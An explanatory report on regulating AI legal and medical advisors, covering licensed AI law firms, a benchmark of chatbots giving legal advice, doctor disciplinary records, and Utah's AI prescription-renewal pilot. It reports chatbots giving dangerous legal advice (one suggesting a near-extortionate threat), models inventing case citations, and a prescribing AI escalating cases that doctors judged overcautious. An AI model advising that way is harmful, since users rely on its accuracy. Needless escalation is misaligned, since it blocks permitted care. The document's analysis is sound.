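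### Garfield AI, a licensed firm

Garfield AI is one such firm. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court in England and Wales. The SRA granted its licence in March 2025 after an eight-month approval process, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Garfield's software drafts demand letters and court documents and guides the customer through the claim up to trial.

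Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded the firm, described the design to Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*. A language model works within a conventional program whose fixed rules determine each next step, which reduces the scope for invented material.

Before authorising the firm, the SRA sought assurance about how it would check work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models, and it takes each step only after the client approves. Oversight of claims was closer during the launch phase. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

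These safeguards do not appear in the terms of the licence. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists only the general conditions that apply to such firms, none of which concerns AI. The SRA also authorises Garfield to conduct litigation of any size and to do probate work, well beyond small debts. The narrow scope of practice comes from the product's design and the SRA's dealings with the firm. Young is both the chief executive and the head of legal practice, the person responsible for the firm's compliance with its licence. This is common in small law firms, but it means that Garfield has no separate compliance officer.

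The arrangement solves one of the problems with regulating AI, which is that it can be unclear whether the developer of the model or the deployer of the product is responsible. If an update made Garfield's documents worse, the SRA could investigate the firm, restrict its licence or discipline its solicitors under its existing powers. But the SRA would first have to find out, and Garfield's customers are mostly not lawyers and may not notice mistakes, though their opponents and the courts have reason to point them out.

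The firm's first trial took place at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026. Garfield had prepared four witness statements and the trial bundles for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelancer owed about £7,000, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*. A human barrister, instructed shortly before the hearing, argued the case. The court awarded Taquidir the money and dismissed a counterclaim. The judgment is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what the judge thought of the documents.

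News reports differ on how much lawyers contributed before the trial. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* states that no lawyer handled the pre-trial work. Young told Thomas that a lawyer checks every document a language model helps to create before the firm issues it. Both accounts can be true only if checking documents does not count as handling the work.

By June 2026 customers had started more than 600 claims and recovered £500,000, according to the firm's figures in the Law Gazette. That is about £830 per claim started, although some claims were probably still in progress. The figures do not include how many claims failed or how often the lawyers found errors.

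Young says the lawyers rarely need to change an, and the human check may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". People become inattentive when they review work that is nearly always right. But an inattentive reviewer would also make few changes, so a low rate of corrections is weak evidence that the drafts are good. The firm could test whether the lawyers are paying attention by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many they catch. If it removed the check, its solicitors would still be liable for documents that none of them had read.

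In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which advises on visas and citizenship. Its system applies encoded immigration rules and flags cases for human input when they require judgement. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned that such a system may not recognise that a case falls under an exception nobody encoded. Lund also doubts that existing complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no lawyer exercised judgement. As of April 2026, no other country had authorised firms of this kind.

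### Chatbots and the unauthorised practice of law

Most people who ask an AI system for legal advice use a general-purpose chatbot, which has no licence that could be revoked. This is mostly lawful in England, where anyone may give general legal advice and only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, are reserved for authorised people. American states are stricter and prohibit the unauthorised practice of law. This usually means that a person without a licence may explain the law in general but may not apply it to someone's situation. For example, an unlicensed adviser may describe how foreclosure works but may not tell a homeowner which motion to file.

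The rule against unauthorised practice is meant to protect people from incompetent advisers who owe them no duty of confidentiality or loyalty. It also protects lawyers from competition. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) summarises research finding that lawyers complain about unauthorised practice more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries to consumers in a given year. Critics of the rule add that many people would get no help without unlicensed advisers. Low-income Americans receive too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems (cited in Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*).

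Whether software can break the rule is unsettled. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that a program for writing wills and other documents was practising law. The state legislature responded by exempting software that carried a disclaimer. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised a claimant and drafted dozens of court filings for her. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool".

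### Testing chatbots against court decisions

Escher and colleagues built UPLBench (UPL stands for "unauthorised practice of law") to measure how often chatbots do what courts have forbidden unlicensed people to do. It contains one test for each of 65 decisions from 33 state and federal courts and other forums. The decisions cover immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law.

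In one decision, a company had drafted a court document for an Ohio couple facing foreclosure and told them to file it themselves. The company agreed to stop giving legal advice in Ohio and to refund its $995 fee. The researchers rewrote the couple's situation in the first person, changed names and other details so that a model could not recall the case, and added three requests. The table shows how they distinguished information from advice for each request.

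| Request | Counts as information | Counts as legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents to file | Explaining the process and the usual defences without favouring one | Naming the document to file, or recommending a strategy for this couple |
| Help with writing them | Copying the couple's own answers into a form they have chosen | Supplying any wording or a template |
| Other authorities to cite | Pointing to places where people can look up cases | Giving any specific citation |

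The researchers gave the tests to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. They ran each conversation three times with the user's location and three times without it, which produced 26,910 responses. Another language model labelled each response using the rubric for that case. Any advice in a response counted, even if it came with disclaimers.

Overall, 58.4% of responses contained legal advice. Rates ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave significantly more advice than older ones (p = 0.0038). Mentioning the user's state raised the rate by a median of 4.4 percentage points.

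A comparison of two Anthropic models suggests that company policy affects how often models give legal advice. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice, but it dropped that instruction from the 2026 version. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. The models also differ in other ways, probably including size, so the policy may account for only part of the gap.

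The models recommended a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81.0% of responses, though only 61.5% contained a firm recommendation. Newer models appeared to do so less often, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). There was a clearer drop within conversations, which a test with only one question would have missed. Between the first and second requests, the referral rate fell in 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 points.

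Many individual labels are debatable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers scored 0.78 with each other, while the labelling model scored about 0.6 with each of them. But the gap between 20% and 88% is too wide for labelling errors alone to explain. The 58.4% average counts every model equally, including small ones from 2023 that few people still use, so it does not estimate how much legal advice the public receives. The researchers also queried the models directly rather than through the consumer apps, which may have extra safeguards.

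More importantly, the benchmark tests whether a chatbot stays within its scope of practice, not whether its advice is competent. A chatbot would fail if it correctly told the Ohio couple which document to file, and pass if it refused to help. Escher and colleagues therefore asked four lawyers to each review ten conversations in their own field.

The lawyers found much of the advice incomplete, misleading or dangerous. They were less concerned about invented cases than about questions the chatbots had failed to ask. Chatbots advising on a car accident did not ask about neurological injuries, although people tend to mention only their broken bones. When asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, they suggested filing for bankruptcy without asking whether the owner could afford to keep the house or would do better to sell it. One chatbot recommended a threat that the reviewer warned might count as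 extortion if a lawyer made it. Another asked an immigrant about visa violations and arrests, although it had no lawyer's duty to keep the answers confidential.

These are useful descriptions of how chatbots fail, but they do not show how often. The reviewers saw 40 conversations along with the researchers' own labels, and they knew that a chatbot had written the answers. They did not compare the answers with those of ordinary lawyers. The study also does not show whether people who follow a chatbot's advice do worse than people with no help, which is the realistic alternative for many people who use chatbots.

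The researchers want bar authorities to enforce the existing law or to bring chatbots under professional oversight through certification. Enforcement alone would be crude, because courts can order an unlicensed adviser to stop, and can fine or jail a human one, but the law of unauthorised practice has no procedure for supervising an adviser that continues to practise. A regulator could use UPLBench for supervision by rerunning it on each new version of a chatbot, but only if someone added a measure of whether the advice was right.

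### Invented case citations

Of all AI errors, courts have punished invented citations most visibly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the judge sanctioned lawyers who filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up, then vouched for the opinions when challenged. According to Escher and colleagues, a database maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,199 court cases involving AI fabrications on 16 October 2026. Williams puts the figure at more than 2,293.

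Professional discipline for these errors falls only on the human who signs the document. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that the duties of competence and supervision apply to a lawyer's use of AI, and that the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its content whatever tool produced it. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, took the same position in October 2026, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*. A court can also penalise people who represent themselves, but they have no licence for a regulator to restrict. Neither penalty changes the model, which may generate another fake citation for the next user.

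New York adopted a model rule in 2026 under which a signature certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed any AI-assisted filing. Williams, who works for the state's courts, argues that lawyers lack the evidence to make the judgement such rules require. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, tells lawyers to check AI output in proportion to the tool and the task, but nobody publishes comparable error rates for each tool and task. Review can also miss omissions, because nothing in the draft reveals them. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, but would have to repeat the research to discover that the model left out the precedent that decides the case.

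## Disciplinary records: what they predict and what they miss

A disciplinary record is a practitioner's history of sanctions, restrictions and malpractice payments. It matters most when a doctor moves, because a new hospital or another state's licensing board has no experience of the doctor's work. In the United States, the main collection of these records is the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a confidential federal database.

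### What the data bank holds and who can see it

Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank through the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, and it began collecting reports in September 1990. One of its main aims is to stop incompetent practitioners from hiding their past by moving to another state, according to *Chapter E* of its guidebook. The table shows the main sources of reports about doctors.

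| Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|
| Malpractice insurers and other payers | Payments made for a doctor after a written claim or a judgment |
| Hospitals and other organisations with formal peer review | Restrictions on a doctor's privileges that last more than 30 days and concern competence or conduct; privileges given up during an investigation or to avoid one |
| State licensing boards | Actions against a licence |
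| Government agencies and prosecutors | Exclusions from public health insurance; convictions and civil judgments related to health care |

Reports are due within 30 days, and the data bank keeps them permanently unless someone corrects or voids them.

Hospitals must check the data bank when a doctor applies for privileges and at least every two years after that. Licensing boards may check it, but federal law does not require them to. Doctors can see their own records, and a patient's lawyer can see a doctor's record in limited circumstances. Everyone else gets statistics and a research file without names. Anyone who uses the published data, which now run to June 2026, must agree not to identify individuals, according to the NPDB's *Data Analysis Tool* (2026).

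The American Medical Association persuaded Congress to exclude the public from the data bank, according to Oshel and Steinbrook in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*. They wrote it for the advocacy group Public Citizen, which wants patients to be able to see the names, and Oshel used to be a senior official at the data bank. The best argument for secrecy is that a malpractice payment does not prove a mistake. The Federation of State Medical Boards points out in *About Physician Discipline* that insurers sometimes settle a claim without consulting the doctor or establishing fault. That is a good reason to explain payments to patients, but a weak reason to hide a hospital's finding that a surgeon is unsafe. Patients can usually look up a state board's formal orders, but not the hospital sanctions that may come years earlier.

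The FSMB also runs its own database, with more than two million physician records. When one board disciplines a doctor, the federation takes no more than 24 hours to alert any other state where the doctor holds a licence. Boards that never check the NPDB can therefore learn what other boards have done. But they may not learn about a hospital sanction in another state, because a hospital has to send its report only to the board in its own state. A board can pay the NPDB $2.50 per doctor per year to be notified of every new report. Oshel and Steinbrook found that 32 boards had enrolled no doctors in this service in 2023, and that seven of those had not looked up any names either.

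### How often state boards act

The United States had 1,082,187 licensed doctors in 2024, according to the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025). The number that boards discipline depends heavily on what counts as discipline. The FSMB counted 8,813 board actions in 2017, according to MDLinx's *Top disciplinary actions taken by medical boards*, using categories that include fines, required courses and administrative steps over unpaid fees. Oshel and Steinbrook counted only actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as suspensions, revocations and licences surrendered under investigation, and found 1,489 in 2017 and 1,196 in 2023.

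State medical boards took an average of 0.81 serious disciplinary actions per 1,000 licensed doctors a year between 2021 and 2023, but the rate varied widely between states. Ohio's board took 1.82 per 1,000, while neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17. Indiana's board took 16 actions in those three years and would have taken about 175 at Ohio's rate. Oshel and Steinbrook argue that the differences must come from the boards, because doctors in one state are no more likely to be incompetent or dishonest than those in another.

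That assumption is too strong for small differences. The boards' figures add up to about 1.5 million licences, far more than the number of doctors, because many doctors hold licences in several states. A doctor who is licensed in Wyoming but never treats anyone there lowers Wyoming's rate without making its board any less strict. But neither unused licences nor chance could plausibly produce an elevenfold gap between two neighbouring states.

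Humayun Chaudhry, the FSMB's chief executive, has warned against ranking the boards because they differ in money, staff, independence and legal powers, according to HealthLeaders. The warning is fair to the boards' employees, but patients are no safer if understaffing is the reason a board doesn't act. It also supports the view that counts of disciplinary actions reflect differences between boards more than differences between doctors.

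The rankings may also measure how well boards report their actions to the data bank. Oshel and Steinbrook found no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, and the data bank confirmed that it had received none, but the board's own published statistics differ (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2025).

| Year | Serious actions in the national data | Revocations, suspensions and voluntary surrenders in the state's own table |
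|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 | 61 |
| 2022 | 13 | 29 |
| 2023 | 0 | 33 |

The two columns are not expected to match exactly, because the state's table combines doctors with other professionals the board licenses, and the national data count a surrender as serious only if the doctor was under investigation. But the national data contained nearly half as many actions as the state's table in 2021 and 2022, and none in 2023. The board is unlikely to have stopped disciplining doctors while it continued to discipline everyone else. More probably, reports were missing or late, or the board classified them differently. The data bank nevertheless listed Pennsylvania's boards as complying with the reporting rules.

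### What past behaviour predicts

Even an incomplete record can be useful if it identifies doctors who are likely to cause trouble later. In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (2005), Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues looked for the earliest signs in student files. They compared the files of 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with those of 469 classmates who had no disciplinary record.

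Among the disciplined doctors, 39% had a record of unprofessional behaviour at medical school, compared with 19% of the others. Students with such a record had three times the odds of later discipline (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). The strongest predictor was severe irresponsibility, such as repeatedly failing to turn up for clinical duties, with an odds ratio of 8.5 (1.8 to 40.1). That estimate is very uncertain because few students behaved so badly. Poor grades and low entrance test scores were weaker predictors.

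A worrying student file is a poor way to identify future doctors who will be disciplined, even though the two are strongly associated. Suppose that medical boards eventually discipline 100 of every 10,000 graduates. About 39 of those 100 would have had a worrying file as students, but so would about 1,880 of the other 9,900. Only about 2% of students with such a file would go on to be disciplined. A medical school could reasonably use the file to decide which students need help, but it shouldn't use it to decide which ones to expel.

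Malpractice payments are a more direct sign of trouble in practice. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) covers 66,426 claims from the National Practitioner Data Bank, paid for 54,099 doctors between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of all doctors had two or more paid claims, and they accounted for 32% of all paid claims.

Some of that concentration would arise by chance, since most doctors have no paid claims in ten years and a few will be unlucky twice. The FSMB's census implies that there were about 850,000 licensed doctors in 2010. If the claims had been spread among them at random, doctors with two or more would have accounted for about 7.5% of claims. The real figure is four times that, so some doctors are more likely to have claims than others.

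The risk of another claim also rose with each paid claim. Doctors with three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as doctors with one (hazard ratio 3.11, 95% confidence interval 2.84 to 3.41), and about 24% of doctors with three had another within two years. Risk also varied by specialty. A neurosurgeon's risk of a further claim was about four times a psychiatrist's, because mistakes in brain and spine surgery can do more obvious damage than mistakes in psychotherapy. A hospital that rejected every doctor with two claims would turn away many competent surgeons who take difficult cases.

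In *The PRONE score*, Australian researchers Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2015) turned this kind of prediction into a tool that regulators could use. They analysed nearly 14,000 formal complaints that patients made to state health complaints bodies over 12 years. The score, whose name stands for "predicted risk of new event", gives a doctor up to 22 points based on specialty, sex, number of previous complaints and time since the last one. A higher score means a greater chance of another complaint within two years.

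The score had an area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, of 0.70. If you picked one case in which another complaint followed and one in which none did, the score would rank the first higher 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to decide which doctors should get an early phone call or an offer of training, since little is lost if the prediction is wrong, but suspending anyone on that basis would be unfair. The score also predicts complaints rather than poor care, and patients may complain more about a brusque doctor than about a charming one who misses diagnoses.

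### What hospitals leave out

Public Citizen's 2009 report *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* found that by the end of 2007, 49% of American hospitals had never reported a restriction of a doctor's privileges to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which had been open for 17 years. Before the data bank opened, government officials expected it to receive about 5,000 such reports a year, but it received about 650 a year.

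A small hospital with a few dozen doctors could truthfully have nothing to report in 17 years. But about 5,800 hospitals filed 650 reports a year, which is nearly two per hospital over the period. If every hospital had been equally likely to file each report, only about 15% would have filed none. Differences in size explain some of the gap between 15% and the actual 49%, but probably not all of it, since the total number of reports was also far below what officials had expected.

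Hospitals can avoid filing a report without breaking the rules. The NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* sets out where the duty begins:

- A suspension over a doctor's competence is reportable if it lasts 31 days, but not if it lasts 30.
- If a surgeon needs a supervisor's presence or approval to operate for more than 30 days, the hospital must report it. If the supervisor only reviews the operations afterwards, the hospital should not.
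- A doctor who resigns during an investigation goes on the record, even without knowing about the investigation. A doctor who resigns before it starts does not.
- A routine review that covers every doctor is not an investigation, but a targeted inquiry into one doctor is.

Without a reporting threshold, the data bank would fill up with minor and temporary measures. But hospitals and doctors know where the threshold is and can avoid crossing it. A legal commentary on JD Supra advises doctors to make sure no investigation is open before they resign. Oshel and Steinbrook report that some hospitals agree on a resignation just before an investigation opens or just after it closes, so neither side has anything to declare.

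Such a deal lets the doctor leave with a clean record and the hospital get rid of a dangerous employee without a lawsuit, while the harm falls on the next hospital's patients. The penalty for failing to report is weak compared with these benefits. A hospital that substantially fails in its duty to report can lose, for three years, some of its protection against lawsuits over peer review, but only after a federal investigation and a chance to correct the problem.

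Malpractice payments can also go unrecorded. Payers need to report only payments that follow a written claim, so some encourage patients not to put their demands in writing. If a hospital settles in its own name and the patient drops the claim against the doctor, the doctor may not appear in the data bank. Oshel and Steinbrook call this the "corporate shield" loophole, and it matters more now that most doctors are employees.

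A doctor may keep an unrestricted licence even after the data bank receives a report. By the end of 2023, hospitals and similar organisations had reported restrictions of more than 30 days on 17,054 doctors, and licensing boards had taken any action against only 51.8% of them. Boards had acted against 54.1% of the 933 of them whom colleagues had judged an immediate threat to health or safety. Another 9,837 doctors had five or more malpractice payments, and boards had never acted against 75% of them. A risky specialty could explain the payments, but it is much harder to explain why boards had not acted against nearly half of the doctors whom colleagues considered an immediate danger.

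### Christopher Duntsch

Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon, injured more than 30 patients in and around Dallas between 2011 and 2013, two of whom died. Laura Beil reconstructed the case for ProPublica in *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (2018).

The first warning about Duntsch came during his surgical training in Tennessee when, according to Beil, he avoided a drug test and his supervisors sent him to a programme for impaired doctors. The data bank would not normally record such an episode, because hospitals generally do not report trainees, who hold no privileges of their own.

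Duntsch began operating at Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano, a hospital north of Dallas, in 2011. In February 2012 he operated on a friend, Jerry Summers, who woke up unable to move his arms or legs. The hospital took Duntsch off surgery for less than 31 days while it reviewed the case. In March, soon after returning, he performed a routine back operation on Kellie Martin, who bled to death. Duntsch resigned in April and left with a letter from the hospital stating that all concerns about him were closed and that it had never restricted or suspended his privileges. The hospital did not report him to the data bank.

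The data bank's current guidebook requires hospitals to report a doctor's resignation if it happens during an investigation or in return for the hospital dropping one. Accounts of the case often say that the hospital had no duty to report, because Duntsch's time away was too short and his resignation was voluntary. Under the guidebook's rule, however, the duty depends on what the hospital had agreed with Duntsch and whether its review had really ended. An outsider reading the letter could not have known either of these things.

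In July 2012 Dallas Medical Center gave Duntsch temporary privileges while it was still checking his references. Within days, one patient, Floella Brown, suffered a fatal stroke after surgery, and another, Mary Efurd, lost the use of her legs. The hospital stopped him from operating but did not report him either. Hospitals still do not have to file a report when a doctor's fixed-term temporary privileges expire during an investigation, provided that the doctor could not have renewed them.

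Robert Henderson, the surgeon who tried to repair the damage to Efurd's spine, complained to the Texas Medical Board and phoned Duntsch's former supervisors. Duntsch kept operating elsewhere for almost a year, until the board suspended his licence in June 2013. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring an elderly person, Efurd, and he received a life sentence.

A hospital that searched the data bank in the summer of 2012 would have found nothing about Duntsch's patients at Plano. The FSMB's alerts could not have helped, because no board had yet disciplined him. Better prediction would not have made a difference either, because malpractice claims take years to settle and Duntsch did most of the damage within two years. The information was in hospital committee files and the memories of operating theatre staff, and Henderson found out more with a few phone calls than a search of the data bank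 would have revealed.

### Low counts can mean safety or silence

The number of doctors with disciplinary records depends on how many behave badly, how many of those are caught, and how many of those cases are reported. Suppose that in one state 4 in 1,000 doctors are dangerous and the authorities detect and record 20% of them. In another state, 1 in 1,000 is dangerous and the authorities detect and record 80%. Both states will show 0.8 cases per 1,000 doctors, although patients in the first are four times as likely to have a dangerous doctor.

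Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Serious board actions fell by about a fifth between 2017 and 2023, which could mean that doctors improved, that boards became more lenient or that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted the boards' work. A hospital that starts to review its surgeons' results more carefully will probably report more surgeons, and will then look more dangerous than a hospital that does not check.

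The prediction studies share this limitation because they measure bad practice by recorded events. Papadakis and colleagues could not tell which of the disciplined doctors' classmates had practised just as badly without being caught. If irresponsible people attract more complaints than others for the same quality of work, the study overstates how much more dangerous they are.

More reports will not solve the problem unless somebody measures how many are missing. Oshel and Steinbrook want the data bank to be able to audit hospitals' reporting of sanctions. Auditors could read the peer-review minutes of a random sample of hospitals and count the restrictions that should have been reported. If they found 50 and the data bank had received reports of 20, it would be missing about 60% of such restrictions. The audit would still not detect a dangerous surgeon whom no committee had discussed.

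### What a record for AI advisors would have to identify

A doctor's record follows one person whose identity stays the same for life, but an AI advisor has no such identity, because the same model can appear in many products and a product can change its model without changing its name. Some proposals for licensing clinical AI include a public database of disciplined models, and some new laws require developers to report serious incidents. A database entry or incident report would have to identify at least four things to warn the next user.

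| What the record identifies | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Developer | To find who can correct the model, and which other models may share the fault |
| Model version | To tell whether the fault began with an update or survived one |
| Deployer | To find who wrote the instructions, connected the tools and chose the users |
| Use | To avoid judging an advisor that summarises letters by its errors in drug dosing |

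GPT-4-turbo, the model that Miranda and colleagues compared with doctors, is an example of why one of these is not enough. In 2024 it ran in that Portuguese company's app for doctors, in OpenAI's ChatGPT and in Microsoft's Copilot. Suppose it had recommended the same dangerous dose of a blood thinner twice in each product.

Suppose three products use the same version of an OpenAI model, and each receives two reports of the same error. A record organized by product name would show three unrelated products with two reports each, and no reports for a fourth product built on the same model. A record organized by developer would count all six reports against OpenAI as a whole, including its models that don't have the fault. Only a record organized by model version would show six reports of one error and let the fourth product's deployer learn of it.

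But suppose all six reports came from the app for doctors, because its deployer had connected the model to an outdated drug database. A record that listed only the model version would wrongly implicate ChatGPT and Copilot. If the record also named the deployer, an investigator could see that the model had made the error in only one product, and would look first at what that deployer had added. The other products' clean records would count as evidence only if people also asked them dosing questions and their deployers looked for errors.

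A deployer could also withdraw a product after several reports and relaunch it under a new name with the same model and instructions, much as Duntsch moved from one hospital to the next. To prevent this, the record would need an identifier that the deployer could not change, perhaps one that the developer issued for each version and every product had to declare. Some deployers rent a model through a general name that always points to the developer's latest version, so they may not know which version gave a particular answer unless the developer tells them.

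Permanent records suit doctors but work differently for models, which developers may replace within months. If each new version started with an empty record, no record would grow long enough to predict anything. But if each version inherited all its predecessors' reports, developers would be penalised for faults they had already fixed. A better rule would link each version to the one before it and keep an old report active until the developer had repeated the questions that went wrong and shown that the new version answered them safely.

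The record would also need an estimate of how often people used each product, because six errors in 10,000 dosing questions are far more worrying than six in 10 million. Even then, a deployer that checked its advisor's answers carefully would report more errors than one that did not. An AI regulator, unlike a medical board, could get around this by putting the question behind a reported error, many times and in different wordings, to every product that runs the same model version, including those with no reports.

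## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system from Doctronic help renew prescriptions, and since October it has let another, from Nolla Health, issue new prescriptions for acne. Both work under staged authorisation, which means they start under close supervision and are allowed to do more as evidence accumulates. These trials are the closest thing so far to a supervised period of practice for an AI advisor.

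### The regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product that existing rules would forbid, for a limited time and under a regulator's supervision. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can waive a rule only if the agency in charge of the field also signs the agreement. For medicine, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to twelve months, and the office may extend it twice, by twelve months each time.

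The division promises not to take action for unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal within agreed limits, but Doctronic did not receive a licence. The promise appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

The division also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This promise will matter most in the later phases, when the AI can send a renewal to a pharmacy before any doctor has read it. The office tells the public that named professionals are responsible for what the AI does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". Patients can still sue, but the agreement removes the threat to the licence of a doctor who is only named on the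 prescription.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic's original list of 192 drugs covers common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and several blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

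A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the medicine's label. The system compares the label with the patient's history in Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system recommends one.

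Otherwise it escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. It must do this if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the drug may be causing harm. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and refer it to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

A dispensing history shows which drugs a patient collected, but not what has happened since. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a hospital may have stopped a drug while the prescription still looks active, or that a patient may not mention newly diagnosed kidney disease. It also concedes that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

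The office nevertheless decided against requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record. It recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why any decline. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the office was reasonably concerned that a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It also argued that a strict rule would add little safety because doctors were reviewing every renewal, but the pilot's later phases would remove that safeguard.

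### Phases, reports and insurance

The agreement sets out three phases of review:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The office has since made the first phase stricter. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will have to check 2,250 renewals before all the drugs on it can advance. The agreement lists the measures to be used, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

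Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the numbers of renewals approved and refused, the doctors' agreement rates, complaints and a random sample of anonymised cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal if it "becomes aware" of that harm. This condition is a weakness because the patient's own doctor will often be the first to see a side effect. Doctronic does not alert that doctor to the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although it sends the data to Surescripts, where the doctor's record system may pick it up. A doctor who does not know that Doctronic renewed the prescription has no reason to report the problem to the company.

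The office states that companies in the sandbox must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. The agreement Doctronic signed in 2025 has no such clause. In May 2026 the office reviewed the company's terms of service, which stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and exempting prescription renewals made under the pilot from the cap. It now says publicly that its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

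### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal is a clinical decision that requires considering the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it learned of the pilot only after the system was live.

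The directors of the AI office and the licensing division refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They did not dispute that the board had found out late. The delay is hard to excuse, because Doctronic had promised in its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, to share performance results with the board.

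Doctronic's founders answered that "the status quo is the biggest risk", arguing that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*). But one of the founders, Matt Pavelle, has attributed only about 30% of missed medication to difficulty in getting a prescription, and nobody has yet shown that the pilot makes patients take their medicine more reliably.

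The board's argument also has a gap, because the fair comparison for the AI is ordinary practice rather than a careful reassessment. The office pointed out in May that clinics often handle renewals in a queue, and that a covering doctor may approve them with little review of each patient. The office admits that national data on how thoroughly doctors review renewals are limited, so neither side can yet show whether the AI or ordinary practice is safer.

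The advocacy group Public Citizen backed the board in May. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) demanded that doctors' oversight be "substantive, not symbolic". The state did not suspend the pilot, but it stopped Doctronic from renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, or butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

The office also proposed extra checks for three drugs that prevent blood clots. The system would have to ask about bleeding before each renewal, and a doctor would have to see the patient after about 90 days. Current laboratory results would also have to be on file, which seems to conflict with the office's statement in the same memorandum that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The medical board now has a working group that meets with the office regularly and comments on new proposals.

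### The first results

The state has published figures for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the rest. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor had found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The doctors considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

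At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and both doctors would question about 22. About 87 other patients would go to a doctor unnecessarily.

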